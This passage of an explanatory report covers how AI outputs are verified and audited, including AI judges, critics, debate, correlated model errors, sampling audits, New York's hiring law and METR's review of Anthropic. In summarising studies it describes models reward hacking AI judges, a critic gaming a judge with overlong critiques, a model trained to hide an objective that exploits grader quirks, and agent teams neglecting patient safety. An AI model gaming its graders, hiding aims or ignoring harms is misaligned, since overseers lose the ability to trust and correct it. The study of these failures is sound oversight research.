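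AI tools that retrieve real documents fabricate less but still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this kind. Newer versions may be more accurate. The library also reports a court rule requiring people to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A filing could meet both requirements and still lose the case.

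**Is the source right?** A judgment can exist and say what the lawyer claims even though a higher court has overturned it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. A scientific paper may contain a mistake that nobody has found, and no lookup tool can reveal it.

A sound legal authority can still be a poor choice. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. The only check she lists for this kind of mistake is review by a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

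### Forecasts and judgements

If an AI system forecasts that a defendant has a 70% chance of being arrested again, one outcome can't show whether the forecast was good, because about three in ten defendants with an accurate 70% forecast won't be arrested again. Someone has to collect many such forecasts and check whether they are calibrated. If judges detain the defendants with the highest scores, they prevent some of the outcomes that would have tested the forecasts.

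A court can verify the facts behind a forecast of whether a defendant will be arrested before the outcome is known. It can confirm the defendant's age and previous convictions, and recalculate the score using the published method. These checks would catch a score based on another person's criminal record, but they would not show that the method predicts arrests accurately.

Some judgements never have a right answer to be checked against. If two experienced caseworkers disagree about whether a claimant's hardship is exceptional, a third opinion gives a majority, but all three may have overlooked the same thing. The office can verify parts of the decision, such as whether the claimant has missed her rent and whether the draft considered every factor the regulations mention, but how much weight to give each factor remains a matter of judgement.

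The office could remove the uncertainty by defining exceptional hardship as three missed rent payments, and a program could then verify every decision. But a claimant who had paid her rent by going without food would fail the test. Making a decision easier to verify can change what is being decided, so the office should adopt such a definition only if it is also fair.

### What verification controls

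Verification can stop a bad output before anyone acts on it. The benefits office could program its system to hold every letter until its figures pass a set of checks. Unlike a tired caseworker, the program would run the same checks on every letter.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 drafts are wrong: 80 have errors in arithmetic, 70 rely on a misread document and 50 misjudge a claimant's hardship. A program that correctly recalculates every total would block the 80 drafts with arithmetic errors. The other 9,920 would pass, and 120 of them would still be wrong. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a draft is wrong from 2% to about 1.2%. The overall catch rate is 40%, but the check catches all of the arithmetic errors and none of the other two kinds.

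The wording of the result matters too. A caseworker who sees "verified" on a draft may assume that someone has checked the whole decision. From a longer label, such as "Totals recalculated from the figures in the draft", she can tell that she still has to compare those figures with the payslips.

The office can add checks for other errors once someone has described them precisely enough to test. It might require a link to a payslip for every wage figure, or hold any refusal in which one month's income is much higher than the rest. Properties that are hard to define, such as whether a letter is clear, still need a human reader or perhaps another AI. The office may not think to add a check for back payments until a claimant has lost her benefit because of one and appealed.

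## Can another AI do the checking?

A second AI system can read every draft letter in the benefits office, including parts that no fixed program can test, such as the reasons for calling a claimant's hardship exceptional. It costs little and works at any hour. But it also makes mistakes, possibly the same ones as the first system. Organisations use AI checkers in four main ways, each of which leaves different work to people.

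| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Reads an output and passes, fails or scores it | Find out how often the judge is wrong |
| Critic | Points out specific errors | Confirm or dismiss each one, and allow for errors it missed |
| Self-check | Rereads and corrects its own output | Nearly everything they did before |
| Debate | Two models argue for and against an answer | Decide who is right, or choose and test an AI judge |

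### Two checks that miss the same errors

Suppose 200 of the office's 10,000 drafts are wrong and two AI checkers each catch 80% of them. The office holds a draft if either checker flags it. The first checker misses 40 wrong drafts. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 80% of those 40, and 8 go out. If both checkers miss the same drafts, the second catches nothing new and all 40 go out.

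Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to calculate the result. If the checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the wrong outputs, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both miss 20% of errors, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0 gives the 8 escaped errors, and a correlation of 1 gives the 40.

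Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the benefits office, about 20 errors would escape at the higher correlation and 16 at the lower. A more accurate second checker could help more than one from a different family. If it caught 90% of errors instead of 80%, about 13 would escape even at the higher correlation.

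Mixing model families had an even smaller measured benefit. With the same method, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the families were mixed.

Adding an independent checker also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct drafts, one checker flags 490 of them, but two independent checkers together flag about 956.

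### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These shared errors distort grading, because a model acting as judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. The judges in the study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves.

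In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often overruled it.

Models also share failures on questions with open answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 open-answer mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). No vote or other method of choosing among those models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Because 17 is a small count, the true share of shared failures could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. When Chen removed the options from multiple-choice science questions, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%.

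Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges could raise that number only to about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

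Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Forecasts don't have this problem, because they can be checked against what happened, and models' forecasting errors were more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

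### From a verdict to a specific error

A critic's objection is easier to check than a judge's score because it points a person to a particular place in the output. The best-known early critic was CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained in 2024 to find bugs in AI-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that it caught more bugs than people working without help, and that on code with natural errors, its critiques were preferred to human ones in 63% of cases. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, though a person working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

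Newer AI checkers find many errors, but not all. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using several checkers helped in this case.

All seven errors that the systems missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system mentioned it. If the 11 systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Those systems also made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, which would be a lot for a person to check. Many were probably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

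Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed a system called OSVERIFY to filter out unfounded objections before a person sees them. They reasoned that finding an error requires a search through the whole solution, while checking an alleged error requires attention to only one point. OSVERIFY examines a mathematical solution in three steps:

1. A model divides the solution into two parts, then usually divides each part again.
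2. A proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each part. It casts a wide net, so some of its objections are mistaken or trivial.
3. A validator considers each objection separately and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times per objection. If the share of "serious" verdicts on any one objection reaches a set threshold, OSVERIFY rejects the solution.

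The researchers compared this with asking the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole solution. For both methods, they set the threshold to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%. They also tried a version with a validator trained to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. The table gives the catch rates with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Solutions | 16 verdicts on the whole | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
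|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (mathematics problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVERIFY left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to read, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. Asking for more verdicts on the whole solution eventually stopped helping. Extra verdicts give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but they don't help when the model usually accepts a particular wrong solution.

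Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 AI-written solutions to research problems, of which 50 are right. At the rates for research problems, the 16-verdict method would leave them about 657 to read, and OSVERIFY about 447. Both would keep roughly 48 of the right ones. OSVERIFY would more than halve the reading, but nearly nine in ten of the solutions that pass it would still be wrong.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the results. They also deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. With stronger models, OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived correction. These findings don't give a catch rate because nobody knows how many mistakes the preprints contained.

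The benefits office could copy the design but should set its own threshold. Mathematicians with hundreds of attempts at a problem can discard the rejected ones unread. The office has to decide every claim, so a caseworker must look at each flagged draft. The office might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors.

### Checking one's own work

Self-checking is the cheapest arrangement to set up because the office needs no second system. In Ahuja's tests on financial documents, having the AI check its work against the source slightly reduced the amount people had to review, but average accuracy was 94.8% with or without this check.

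The second pass did improve citations, raising the share of quoted passages that appeared in the source from 93.3% to 95.2%. This is probably because the AI can check a quotation by searching the document, but to recheck a conclusion it has to repeat the reasoning that produced it. A benefits system that mistook a back payment for regular wages may well make the same mistake on a second reading.

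### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

An AI checker can also fail because of what people tell it. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs written by a smaller model. Each brief gave nine figures for three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up any figure in the companies' official filings. Lijo told it to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

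In one test, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up an average of 7.2 fewer figures per brief, looked up none in 29 of the 40 reviews, and missed nine of the 12 errors. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

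The reviewer could still recognise errors as well as before. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It skipped the lookups because it relied on a false error rate of 3%. From that rate, it correctly calculated that missed errors would take up an average of 18 minutes per brief, less than the 27 minutes needed for a full check.

Lijo warned the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Errors got through in 17.5% of the briefs. In a separate test, Lijo gave the reviewer no information about the drafter, and it checked every line of all 20 briefs.

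The experiment tested only one reviewer model, with planted errors and costs stated in advance. Even so, it suggests that the benefits office should give its AI checker an error rate only if the office has measured it, rather than pass on a supplier's accuracy claim.

### Two models and a judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. They hoped that a judge who could not find the flaw in a false answer would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. In experiments up to 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but not consistently when everyone had the same information.

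Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps in the second situation. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, compared with hearing only from the model that gave the answer. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

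Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. On these tasks, an office could get nearly the same result with just a critic and a judge.

Debate may be more useful in training. Developers often train a model on an AI judge's scores, and the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%.

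In early runs, however, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long critiques. It wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They could detect the flaw partly because the mathematics problems had known answers.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. The gain from debate is real, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

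AI judges had less consistent results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models were still much more accurate than the human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that, after a debate, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right about 78.5% of claims on COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for human judges. People may gain more from a debate than AI judges do and still be less accurate afterwards.

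### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

When several AI agents work together, each may leave the checking to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

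With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, in a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

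The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to assume a problem belongs to someone else. The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Compared with single agents, teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the recommender task. The researchers also used another AI to label the behaviour, so their explanation depends on an AI's judgement.

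Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements and one agent was responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any file. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

A benefits office that uses one AI to check income, another to check residence and a third to check the wording of letters could approve a draft that contradicts itself, because each AI might pass its own part. The office should therefore make one checker, human or AI, responsible for the whole decision.

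### More oversight, or trust in another system?

Supporters of AI checking point out that people cannot read everything carefully. An AI can read all 10,000 drafts and direct caseworkers to the doubtful ones, and the caseworkers still make the decisions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in their fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. When people took over the 280 sentences it was least confident about, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could see the evidence the AI had found. When they saw its verdict and confidence too, they relied on it too much.

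Critics reply that the office still doesn't know which drafts to trust, because it doesn't know when the second AI is right to pass one. Adding a third AI to check the second would raise the same question. If the systems share a blind spot, their agreement makes a wrong draft look more trustworthy.

People could supply the independence that AI checkers lack, but they can lose it when AI helps them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models and 0.41 between those of people and a model. Groups of three people working without AI were right on 36.7% of the questions that one of the models got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups choosing from a list of AI suggestions. The groups were not randomly assigned, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also tried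 260 ways of combining human and AI answers, and on average these did no better than the more accurate of the two alone.

Both sides are partly right, because flagged drafts require less trust in the critic than unflagged ones. When a critic flags a figure and links to the payslip, the caseworker can confirm the error herself, and a mistaken flag takes her only a few minutes to check. When the critic flags nothing and she therefore doesn't look, she relies entirely on the critic to have caught any errors. AI checking helps her catch errors she would have missed, but for drafts that pass, she has to trust the critic as well as the system that wrote the draft.

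To settle this for its own work, the office would have to measure what gets past both systems. It could plant 50 realistic errors and run both checkers. If each catches 80%, about two errors should get past both if their misses are unrelated, and about ten if they have the same blind spots. But planted errors may not resemble the drafting system's own mistakes, which a similar checker is most likely to share. Caseworkers should therefore also decide some of the passed drafts afresh, without seeing either AI's opinion. The office could then compare escaped errors and false alarms with the same caseworkers' results in the same time without AI.

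Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no known answers. The office asks each checker separately whether a claimant's income is above the limit and whether it is at or below the limit. Exactly one of the correct answers is yes, so if both checkers say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. But the test misses the mistake if both have counted the back payment as wages, because they will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, just as they would if the claimant really earned too much.

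## What can an audit show, and what can it miss?

The benefits office can estimate how many errors get past both its AI systems and its caseworkers by picking finished decisions at random and having senior staff decide those claims again. The letters have already gone out by then, but a few hundred decisions can support conclusions about all 10,000. The auditors shouldn't see the original decision first, because it may anchor them. Lijo similarly recommends that, in studies of AI at work, auditors judge finished work without knowing whether the worker had AI help.

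American states audit food assistance in much this way. Chohlas-Wood explains that each month a state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and gather new information about their circumstances. They count a payment as wrong only if it differs from the correct amount by more than a set tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024). Because they look beyond the file, they may find income from a job that the household never disclosed. They also record where each error arose and what caused it, such as a caseworker mistyping wages, so the agency knows what to fix. But the sample includes only households receiving benefits, so it misses families that the state wrongly refused.

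### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditors decide *n* claims again and find no errors. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, the office sets this chance to 5% and solves for *e*:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the office checks a sample of 300 decisions and finds no errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that if the rate were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would contain no errors at most about 5% of the time.

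Given the benefits office's costs, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below 0.85%. Lijo calculates that to certify a rate below this, the office must check 352 decisions and find no errors. A system that is wrong 2% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. But a system that is wrong only 0.2% of the time still fails about half the time, because a single error in the sample is enough to fail it. Allowing for one error would require checking about 560 decisions.

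These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 75%, the office needs about 470 clean decisions instead of 352.

Sampling can estimate how often common errors occur, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditors would have to examine about 30,000 decisions, which is three months of the office's work. Missing a rare fault can be serious if, for example, it cuts off a severely disabled person's income. Once someone has noticed such a fault, perhaps through an appeal, a program can search every past decision for the same pattern.

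### Choosing which decisions to audit

An office that already suspects a problem with one kind of claim can check a larger share of those claims. In the earlier example, the system made 80 of its 100 errors on 120 claims from grandparents raising their grandchildren. If auditors check 100 of those claims and 300 of the other 9,880, they should find about 67 errors among the 100 and probably one or none among the 300.

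The auditors then have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all claims. Grandparents make 1.2% of claims, so the overall error rate is about 0.012 × 67% + 0.988 × 0.2%, or 1%. Dividing 67 errors by 400 decisions would give 17%, which is far too high because the auditors deliberately oversampled the group with the higher error rate.

The office can also sample by risk, which gives the technical team more errors to learn from. In the example with confidence scores, 2,000 low-scoring drafts contained 150 errors and the other 8,000 contained 50. An audit of 400 low-scoring drafts would find about 30 errors, compared with about eight in a random sample of 400 from all drafts. But it would provide no evidence about the other 8,000, which nobody reads, so the office should keep part of every audit random. Random selection also makes it harder for staff to predict which files will be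 audited and take extra care with them.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Auditors can measure the caseworkers themselves by slipping known errors into their normal work, a method called error seeding. The share of planted errors that the caseworkers find is an estimate of their catch rate, and from it the auditors can estimate how many genuine errors there were:

genuine errors ≈ genuine errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

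Suppose the auditors plant 40 errors among 10,000 drafts. The caseworkers find 30 of them, along with 150 genuine errors. The estimated number of genuine errors is 150 × 40/30 = 200, so the caseworkers missed an estimated 50.

The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the genuine ones. If the caseworkers catch only half of the genuine errors, there were 300 in total, and 150 escaped, three times as many as the office thinks. Auditors can make the test more realistic by copying mistakes from past appeals. But somebody eventually noticed those mistakes, so the test still lacks the ones that are hardest to find.

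Planting more errors makes the result more precise but less realistic. With 40 planted errors, the catch rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Planting 200 would halve that margin but raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 4%, and reviewers may catch more errors when errors are more common. The office must also remove every planted error before the letters go out.

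### Auditing a system or an organisation

Auditors can also examine the AI system as a whole, or the people who build and run it. The office's own staff can do this in an internal audit. They know the work and can open any file, but they report to managers who may prefer good news. In a commissioned audit, the office hires an outside firm. The office can neither choose nor dismiss a fully independent auditor, such as a state comptroller. Laws and companies often use "independent" more loosely, to include firms that the audited party has hired.

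An audit of results checks whether the decisions were right, while an audit of procedures checks whether the office trained its caseworkers, gave them enough time and acted on complaints. Auditing procedures can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone and can explain why errors occur. But an office can follow every procedure and still make bad decisions.

The two kinds of audit also support each other. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for auditing hiring software and treats checks on governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous statistical test of the software's results. An auditor who calculates error rates from a supplier's data needs some reason to think the supplier recorded them properly.

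### What auditors can see

Some auditors can only send a system questions and read its answers. This is enough to prove that a fault exists. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. Proving that a fault does not exist is much harder this way, because the auditors may never think of the question that would expose it.

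Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors who have a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can study its internal activity and search systematically for inputs that make it fail. They can also train it a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it did not show when prompted. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, documentation and training data.

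| Access | What auditors can establish | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How the system responds to the inputs they try | Behaviour on inputs they don't try |
| Weights and training data | What the system learned from, and some of the causes of its behaviour | How people use the system |
| Company records and interviews | What staff knew, decided and did | Whatever the company omits or records wrongly |

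In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this argument. They trained a language model to pursue an aim that it would not admit to. The model tried to please the automated graders used in its training by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

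The successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's internal activity and prompted it to behave in revealing ways. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and the team's failure may be partly due to its own choices. The training data also included documents describing the graders' quirks, a strong clue for anyone who searched it. A developer that accidentally created a hidden aim might have no such documents.

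### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require companies to audit commercial algorithms for bias and publish the results. It covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the software.

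The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex, race and ethnicity. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers have to publish the ratios, but the law does not set a minimum.

For software that gives candidates a score, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias because it doesn't reflect how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so their ratio is 1. But if men have all of the top 20 scores and the employer interviews only those 20 candidates, no women get an interview.

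An app that gives 6 out of 9 for English to someone speaking German could easily pass these audits if it treated men and women equally badly. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules require historical data, but this can come from other employers that use the same software, whose applicants may be quite different. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability among the problems they met when they built a tool to carry out these audits.

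Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Of 391 employers that *Null Compliance* (2024) examined, 18 had posted audit results and 13 had posted notices for candidates. The rest may not have broken the law, which applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law.

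The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

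The department relied on complaints to find other violations. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that it received only two in two years. The number may be low partly because complaints did not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made a small set of test calls to the city's telephone hotline about hiring software, 75% went to the wrong place. Much like planted errors, the calls exposed a fault that the department could not have seen in its own complaint records.

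Applicants also can't complain about software they don't know about. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The 32 companies in the review had at least published something, but neither review could estimate how many other companies should have done so.

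### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, the evaluation group that studied the AI-written patches, much deeper access than New York's auditors usually need. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's research was accelerating and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Faster research would leave less time to notice problems in one model before that model helped build the next.

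According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for 11 weeks between August and October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

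Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered informal polls in which employees said, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but it treated this as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount, because people may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

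Readers cannot examine most of the other evidence. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but it could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers accelerate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

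The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But withholding the evidence leaves readers relying on METR's word. That matters more here because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report some disagreement within METR's team. Another expert might have reached a different figure, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the evidence.

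Access still changed what the public learned. METR could compare the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version. The public report said that AI had sped up research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

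METR had less access in two of its other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In its review of a report from February, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate, and accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another section of the August report, using only Anthropic's internal version. Reviewers with this level of access can find gaps in an argument, but they can't tell whether the company left out a document that would have contradicted it.

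### Levels of assurance

Because "audited" can mean many things, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making.

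Level 1 was the best practice in AI when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which requires auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on company statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible because the necessary techniques and organisations don't exist.

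METR's work at Anthropic had some features of a level 2 audit, such as internal data and interviews, but it was narrower, covering only the pace of Anthropic's research and AI's contribution to it. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. A company that can remove a question from an audit, whatever its reason, limits what the auditors can rule out.

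*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that talk of auditing is getting ahead of the science. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. An accountant can compare a company's stated cash with its bank balance, but there is no comparable figure for whether a model would try to escape human control.

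This objection is strong for that risk and weaker for others. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who can copy a model's weights, and whether the public and private versions of a report agree. But if they check only these things, readers may take a successful audit of procedures as evidence that the model is safe.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

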